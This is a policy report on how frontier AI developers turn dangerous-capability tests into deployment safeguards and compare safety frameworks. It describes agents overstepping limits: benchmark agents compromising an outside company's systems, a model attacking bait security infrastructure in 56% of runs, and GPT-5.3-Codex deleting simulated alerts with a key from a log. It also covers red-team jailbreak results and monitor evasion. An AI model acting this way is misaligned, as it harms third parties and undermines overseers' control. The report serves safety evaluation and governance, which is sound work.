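# From Dangerous-Capability Tests to Deployment Safeguards in Frontier AI Models

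## Dangerous-capability tests and the safeguards they trigger

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, a company usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for instance by guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon, or by breaking into a well-defended computer network on its own. If the model does well enough on these tests, the company restricts the public version using safeguards, a term for any measures that lower the chance of a capability leading to harm. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters, reserve some functions for users who have verified their identity, and monitor account activity over time.

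Most large developers publish a policy, called a frontier safety framework, that ties the tests to the safeguards. In it, a company names the capabilities it tests for, sets a capability threshold for each (a level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards) and commits to having those safeguards ready in time. These policies address extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic (2023) gave nearly the same figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ordinary phishing and malware fall below that threshold, and companies deal with them under their general usage rules.

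### The main risk areas

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, persuasion and political strategy. Companies have since concentrated their testing on a shorter list.

In biology and chemistry, the worry is that a model could make scarce expertise widely available. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Many of the tests ask the model to find the error in a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, because people mostly learn to do this through laboratory work.

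A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful to real attackers.

The ability to do AI research is a less direct danger. A model that greatly speeds up AI development could lead to other dangerous capabilities before anyone has built safeguards for them.

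An AI model acting autonomously can cause harm without a malicious user. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals), described agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps this ability in a separate research category because the threat models for it are less mature.

Nearly all of these abilities also have good uses. A security team checking its own network may type the same request as a criminal attacking it. Requests that can be legitimate or harmful, depending on who asks and why, are called dual-use requests, and they cause much of the difficulty in designing safeguards.

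### What each kind of test measures

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. Refusals would hide some of that ability, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, often called a helpful-only model, with the strongest settings and supporting software available. A determined attacker would look for the same advantages. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

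A refusal test works the other way round. Testers send the model requests that it should turn down and count the unsafe answers. A good score carries no information about ability: a weak model and a very strong one can refuse equally reliably. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company drew on difficult conversations from real use and switched off the surrounding filters, so that the scores reflect the model's own behaviour. (A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

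A separate question is propensity, meaning whether a model would do something harmful without being asked. Shevlane and colleagues called tests for this "alignment evaluations". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one prompted by an accident in which AI agents working through a hacking benchmark compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that benchmark and set up surrounding security infrastructure as bait, to see whether a model would attack it instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. Astra is the better hacker, so a capability test would have ranked it as the more dangerous model.

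Finally, a safeguard test measures how well the protection works. Testers might count how many harmful conversations a filter catches, or how many hours a skilled person needs to get round it.

### One model from test to release

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming agent that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers almost every step between the test results and the restrictions.

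OpenAI ran three sets of tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. The first used professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a program or server to retrieve a hidden string. The second, CVE-Bench, measured how consistently the model could find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and the model succeeded 90% of the time. The third, the Cyber Range, was a set of 15 simulated network intrusions. The model completed 12 of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

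Each test had an indicative threshold, a score that counts as evidence that a model may have reached the capability threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. However, the simulated networks had fewer defences and less clutter than real ones, and OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. The model also solved none of the harder multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security firm, which was some evidence against High. OpenAI decided it could not rule out High and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

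The next step was a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm, by what route, and where the AI would make a difference. OpenAI concluded that the danger lay in sustained campaigns by organised attackers, and that single actions were a poor unit for judging it. From this it derived a blocking rule with three classes of request:

- Low-risk dual use covers educational and ordinary security work, and the model helps fully.
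- High-risk dual use covers such things as complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning. OpenAI trained the model to give the most useful answer it can while leaving out the risky detail, and restricts access to the rest.
- Harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware on someone else's systems, are off limits to everyone.

OpenAI used its term-by-term classification as the basis for several controls that enforce its rules while people use the model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the content and determines whether the user may see it. Flags also accumulate against accounts. Depending on the case, OpenAI may send a user's traffic to a weaker model, issue a warning or ban the account. Customers who often need high-risk dual-use help must verify their identity through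 a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions for approved work.

OpenAI then tested the safeguards on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model responses that it should have flagged (its recall). Only 37.1% of its flags on prompts and 24.1% of its flags on responses were correct (its precision), so most of its flags on this set fell on permitted content. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the monitor would miss less.

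Hired attackers were more successful. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get prohibited help across many different requests, and found six that worked on every example in the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed its own in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

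OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks take effort to find, that account-level monitoring can still detect people who use them, and that it can patch the ones it learns about. Ten hours is a small obstacle for the organised attackers in OpenAI's own threat model, so the argument depends heavily on account enforcement, and the system card gives no measured rate of how often that enforcement catches attackers. OpenAI listed the remaining risks as including undiscovered jailbreaks, attackers who get past vetting, and attackers who split a campaign into innocent-looking pieces.

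Developers then use material from the model's deployment in the next round of tests. OpenAI had already built the monitor's difficult examples partly from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and it included real user conversations in its tests of the model's refusals. Capability tests also need revision. In one Cyber Range exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off the simulated alarms, found a key left in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then collected the flag. OpenAI closed the gap. It built on the same cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections at this level. By September 2026, it had placed GPT-6 Astra in the higher "Critical" class.

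### Where the safeguards sit

Some of these measures are built into the model. The main example is training it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, but *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that this also removes useful science and that a user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. Other safeguards operate outside the model: classifiers, access limits, account enforcement, and monitors that track an agent's actions.

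The company also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the surrounding controls and can train the refusals away. In a 2023 post, METR treated theft separately from misuse by customers. It said that a developer should not deploy a model, even internally, if it could not stop users from getting help with bioweapons. A developer that could not protect the weights from theft should, according to METR, secure them as far as possible and hold off developing further models with such abilities. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2023 between "deployment risks" and "containment risks". The focus here is on safeguards in and around the model, and weight security is covered only where it affects them.

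### From one score to two judgments

The first frameworks appeared in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's took effect on 19 September, with graded safety levels modelled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In it, the company committed to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models. METR published its general account of such policies a week later. In October the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices for companies to consider, without endorsing any particular mix. One was to set risk thresholds and matching safeguards in advance, then reassess the remaining risk.

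OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Staff would run the same evaluations on a model before and after adding safeguards, and grade each result on a scorecard as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release the model only if every score with safeguards was medium or below.

The second score mixes the model's capability with its tendency to refuse. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks when it cooperates and 5% after refusal training, because it declines the rest. The lower score doesn't show an equal drop in danger, because anyone with a working jailbreak still has the model that solves 80%. OpenAI did intend to look for the worst case after mitigation too, but benchmark tasks are designed to measure skill and are poorly suited to finding holes in a filter. They also miss safeguards that act on people, such as identity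 checks and account bans, which have no effect on a score that staff obtain in a laboratory.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach" in its change log. The company now writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, where a capability threshold is relevant, a Safeguards Report on how each route to severe harm is blocked and how well each safeguard performs. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as the level at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at that level may be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as GPT-5.3-Codex was.

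Because OpenAI judges capability and safeguards separately, it knows which judgment to reopen when new evidence appears. A new jailbreak weakens the case for the safeguards but doesn't affect the capability finding. Better tools for running agents may weaken only the capability finding. The separation also prevents a company from making a capable model look incapable by training it to decline test questions.

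The change also replaced a pass mark, "medium or below", which people had to use judgment to assign, with "sufficiently minimize", which has no number attached. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new standard "super vague" and says nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough. The complaint applies beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the median score was about 18%. It found many commitments too loosely worded for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

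## What the published safety frameworks require when a threshold is crossed

A threshold has little effect unless the developer has said what it must do when a model crosses it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set quite different requirements. OpenAI was still using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

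### The stage at which safeguards become compulsory

In each area it tracks, OpenAI sets a Critical threshold above High, for models that open a new route to severe harm. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, for example, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. In AI self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

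Google's main thresholds, called critical capability levels, each describe the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow a foreseeable path to severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their own situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

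The table compares what OpenAI and Google require at each stage. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can assess, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

| Level reached | To continue development | To use the model internally | To release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Weight security | None listed | Safeguards against misuse |
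| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Weight security | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour, for large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | Weight security | None listed | None listed |
| OpenAI, Critical in any area | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Critical-level safeguards | Critical-level safeguards |
| Google, critical level for misuse | Weight security | None beyond existing controls | Safeguards and a safety case |
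| Google, critical level for AI research | Weight security | Safeguards and a safety case, for high-risk uses | Safeguards and a safety case |

Under Google's rules, further development has to wait only for weight security. Without any new safeguards, Google's staff could keep using a model capable of assisting severe cyberattacks, because the company considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. Google is stricter about AI research, where a misaligned model could do damage from inside the company, and requires safeguards for high-risk internal work such as building its own security infrastructure.

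OpenAI's requirement to halt at the Critical threshold is the strictest in the three policies. However, OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt, and its 2025 framework doesn't include one. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that it might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes partial pauses in training, tighter security and wider monitoring. In it, OpenAI also promises to revise the Preparedness Framework but gives no date. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation and said that Astra needed stronger safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still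 "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI therefore worked out Astra's safeguards in separate announcements, before its framework had a general standard for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that the company hadn't settled its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI's safeguards now begin earlier than the 2025 text requires. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, starts with containing models in isolated environments during research, long before OpenAI considers release.

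### What counts as enough

Once OpenAI has to protect a model, its staff list the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a minimum result. The Safeguards Report also covers the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The framework contains no minimum results, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the ones its staff choose.

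To guard against malicious users, OpenAI has to support at least one of three claims for every known route to severe harm. It can argue that users can't get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do an unacceptable amount of damage, or that the people with access won't misuse it.

An appendix pairs each claim with example safeguards and tests. To support the first claim, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, then measure how much effort expert testers need to get past the refusals. For monitoring, it might measure a classifier's recall and precision, how quickly staff patch a known jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can open without detection. For access, it might verify identities, then admit wider groups of users in stages while watching closely for abuse. OpenAI warns against reading these examples as a definitive checklist.

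The UK AI Security Institute's ten-hour jailbreak seriously weakened any claim that users couldn't get prohibited help from GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could still rely on monitoring and account enforcement, which its framework allows if the company finds the evidence convincing. A rule requiring a fixed level of jailbreak resistance might have blocked the release.

OpenAI lists five claims it could make about harm that a misaligned model might cause on its own: the model can't carry out long tasks by itself, it reliably applies human values, it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm, people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or it lacks the permissions to do the damage. Only the cybersecurity row of the framework's main table includes safeguards against misalignment at High, as the LessWrong post also points out. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a misalignment report for any High or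 Critical model as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, an ability it is still studying.

Google assesses whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Its staff may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models can already do. Google acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected harm, to balance safety against innovation.

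Google is more exact about weight security, recommending a level for each critical capability on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. It recommends level 2 for misuse capabilities, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Google may still accept a lower level if its security matches what other companies apply to comparable models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

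### Anthropic's replacement for fixed levels

Under Anthropic's original, more exact rule, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the protections listed in the next AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's 2023 promise to pause if its protections fell behind lasted through version 2.2 of the policy.

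Anthropic had relaxed some requirements before the rewrite. In October 2024 it stopped prescribing particular safeguards for its third level, ASL-3, and instead described the outcomes that safeguards had to achieve. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, went much further by separating what the company will do from what it believes safety requires. The policy now has four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic describes a plan it expects to follow whatever its competitors do, and gives recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to following alone.

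The gap between Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendations for the industry varies. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. These include classifiers no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to block this kind of misuse. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

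To address the threat of new weapons, Anthropic recommends making it unlikely that even well-funded groups could reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It could therefore complete this plan and still not meet the standard it considers necessary.

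Anthropic sets out its goals for improvement in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publishes these goals and grades itself on them, but says they are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such jailbreaks. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence of success. It completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but the policy does not restrict releases when a goal is missed.

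Anthropic justifies releasing a model in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it must estimate the remaining risk and discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant threshold and, if applicable, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that Anthropic has contained the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Outsiders can examine and dispute each claim, which was harder when Anthropic simply stated that ASL-3 protections were in place. But if they find the argument weak, they have no list of required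 controls they could use to show that Anthropic broke its policy.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

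Google assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't name the people or body responsible. It describes the wider structure only as legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the people who approve a release are independent of those who want to ship it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about development and deployment as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year,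 an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that an external researcher would need to judge the overall risk. "Highly capable" means that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic found that this model did not meet the threshold, but noted that the assessment was uncertain.

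Zinner points out that both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research. But the rule for heavily redacted reports depends on whether a particular model is highly capable, so a finding about the whole company doesn't by itself settle whether such a report on Mythos 5.2 would need an outside reviewer.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

All three companies allow for the possibility that a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with less protection. The usual argument is that a model adds less marginal risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

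OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google has no such procedure, but its staff may consider other companies' models among other factors. If a comparable public model has weaker protections, Google's release is "less likely to materially increase risk". Google doesn't require an announcement when this affects a decision, and it doesn't promise to stay ahead of the other company.

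The difference matters if several companies reason this way at once. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and each cites the other's weak filters as a reason not to improve its own. Each may be right that its own release adds little risk, but together they leave attackers with two weakly filtered models to choose from. OpenAI's condition prevents this because two companies can't each have stronger safeguards than the other. The condition works only if OpenAI can compare the safeguards accurately, but developers keep many of the details private.

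Anthropic says it will delay in two situations. The first is when it is about to have a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor at that capability level has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither rule applies if even one close competitor lacks strong protections. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.1 of its framework states explicitly that it is free to do so.

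If Anthropic goes ahead in a high-risk situation partly because other developers would impose the risk anyway, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and press for regulation. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is relatively small.

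### What the law adds

GovAI notes that these voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties, and the legal definitions of serious harm are broader than the companies' own.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its published framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both figures are far below the voluntary Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* could therefore cover an attack on one hospital network that falls well short of that definition.

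The legal document also covers two risks that OpenAI does not track as separate categories in the Preparedness Framework: harmful manipulation, including election interference, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. In the legal document, it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

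The change is smaller for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and the definitions of the upper two closely follow its existing High and Critical thresholds. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added further protections. When it accepts a risk, it has to document its reasoning and the foreseeable circumstances that would invalidate it. It also maintains a plan for investigating safety incidents and reporting them to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

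These duties give regulators a record to inspect and require OpenAI to report some failures it might prefer to handle privately. But the document still sets no required recall rate or minimum resistance to jailbreaks, and the company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from legal requirements even more sharply. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A company's compliance with the law is therefore weak evidence that it has met its voluntary policy, and vice versa.

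### The dispute over discretion

Critics argue that these policies leave the most important step, deciding which safeguards are adequate once a threshold is crossed, to the developer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and the 2025 study of twelve companies' frameworks both criticize wording that is too vague to hold a developer to account. Anthropic's rewritten policy adds to the concern because it drops an unconditional promise to pause that had been in place for more than two years.

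The developers reply that exact rules written in advance work poorly. Google says it can't always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic found its lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer must make and the attackers it must address.

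In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, though the delay had allowed staff to improve them. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

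Anthropic has had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research more than once. Version 3.0 of its framework described AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that overall progress had doubled or that each researcher had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose overall progress in version 3.1, then revised the threshold again in version 3.4 to exclude a case in which AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

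This is good evidence that thresholds are hard to define, but much weaker evidence for dropping a fixed response once a model has crossed one. Anthropic could have kept revising its research threshold and still promised to pause when a model crossed it. It instead justifies ending that promise by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That argument depends on how competitors would behave, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

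The small breaches of 2024 also show that exact rules make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic could identify a three-day delay because its policy set a three-month limit. It responded by extending the limit to six months. Outsiders have no comparable way to catch a lapse when the requirement is to make "a strong argument".

Anthropic recognises this difficulty, and says that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which companies must defend the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary agreements until governments set up such a system. Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with a Risk Report but can't block a release.

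## How test results become a capability decision

The requirements in these policies apply only once a company decides that a model has reached a threshold, or might have. No test can directly show whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI, for example, can't have a novice try to build a biological weapon with a new model's help, so its staff test narrower skills, compare the scores with what human experts can do, and weigh the results alongside the judgment of people who have worked with the model.

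### Choosing a task and a pass mark

A developer starts with a hypothesis about what stops people from causing harm today. For novices trying to make a known biological weapon, OpenAI believes one main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the unwritten skills that scientists pick up at the bench, so all four of its tests for the High threshold in biology use laboratory problems as a proxy for the whole task:

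- The virology test has 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.
- ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published procedures into which the test's makers have introduced serious errors.
- The tacit-knowledge test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on details that people outside the field would struggle to find.
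- TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about procedures that scientists have used in their own laboratories and that aren't available online.

For three of these tests, OpenAI sets the indicative threshold at roughly the 80th-percentile expert score. The thresholds are 31% on the virology questions (from a sample of 36 virologists), 54% on ProtocolQA (19 scientists) and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench (12 scientists). With only 12 people, two or three of them largely determine the 80th percentile. The tacit-knowledge test has a threshold of 80%, based on the most common expert answer to each question.

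Another developer could reasonably choose different thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) uses the same virology test but counts a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. The choice of threshold currently makes no difference, because Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

The Critical threshold in biology concerns experts trying to create new threats, so OpenAI tests prediction and design. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus's protein shell, or capsid, will package DNA. The virus is a harmless one used in gene therapy. The other tests cover the effects of mutations on a human protein, the ability of bat coronaviruses to enter the cells of different mammals, and the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI consulted outside experts on the thresholds for all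 four tests and calls these thresholds preliminary. It chose tasks at some distance from an actual weapon. The coronavirus data, for example, came from experiments with existing spike proteins on particles that couldn't reproduce. Choosing such tasks makes the tests safer but leaves more doubt about what a given score implies.

### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Developers give the model tools, let it try repeatedly and often count the best attempt. ExploitBench, for instance, is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and awards full credit if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. When Anthropic ran the same benchmark, it included a version in which software prompted the model to keep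 trying whenever it stopped early.

Refusals are harder to deal with. A helpful-only model avoids most of them, but the extra training can also change other things. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused a few tasks, and the company suspects this version was worse than the released model at some kinds of scientific reasoning. The helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 on the human-protein test, below the ordinary version's 0.40. OpenAI reports the better of the two scores.

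For the High tests in biology, OpenAI tests a model that can refuse questions, then adjusts its score for refusals. If the model answers c of n questions correctly and refuses r, its raw score is c/n and its refusal-adjusted score is (c + r)/n. The adjusted score is an upper bound because it assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's raw score was 63.3% (38 of 60 questions) and its adjusted score was 90% (54 of 60), which implies that it declined to answer 16 questions fully. It would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach the threshold of 48.

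SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves out refused questions, so its formula is c/(n − r). Astra would have scored about 86% on the tacit-knowledge test by that method. This assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refuses as on the ones it answers, which may be wrong if it refuses the most specialised ones.

### Biology results for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It treats all three as High in biology and chemistry, although none passed every test.

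| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusal-adjusted | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

All three models passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench without any adjustment. On ProtocolQA, Astra would have missed the threshold even if it had answered every refused question correctly, which is fairly good evidence of a weakness. Its tacit-knowledge result depends entirely on how one treats refusals. Both cheaper models have higher raw scores than Astra, but they are unlikely to know more, since Astra refuses more often. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adjusted the scores for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

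GPT-6 Sol missed two of the four thresholds. It fell short by almost ten percentage points on ProtocolQA and by less than one point, or about half a question, on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI doesn't require a model to pass most of the tests, or all four, to count as High. GPT-6 Sol would have failed both requirements, and Astra would have failed the second. OpenAI had already treated the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, as High, and evidently didn't think mixed results justified relaxing the safeguards. It describes Astra's classification as precautionary and says that studies of people working in real laboratories may eventually change it.

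Astra and GPT-6 Sol both missed the thresholds on all four tests for Critical capability. Astra's predictions for viral capsids had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and the threshold was 0.600. A simple method using a freely available protein model scored 0.288. Astra scored 0.40 on the human protein, against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 on cell entry, against a threshold of 0.75. On virus evolution, where lower scores are better, it scored 12.58 and needed 9.40 or less. OpenAI didn't run these tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test.

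These scores don't consistently rise with general ability. GPT-6 Sol narrowly beat Astra on capsids and cell entry, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol beat both on virus evolution. Either the tests measure something specific or differences this small are noise. SecureBio saw clearer gains. When it asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could complete a protein-design task within the time and computing limits. OpenAI lists no Critical threshold for either task.

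Anthropic gave more weight to human judgment when it assessed Mythos 5.1. The model exceeded the company's benchmark on capsid packaging, and on an RNA design task it beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, so it also asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. They found that the model went along with weak plans, made errors that only a specialist would catch and rarely had original ideas. Anthropic decided that these weaknesses kept the model below the threshold for help with new weapons.

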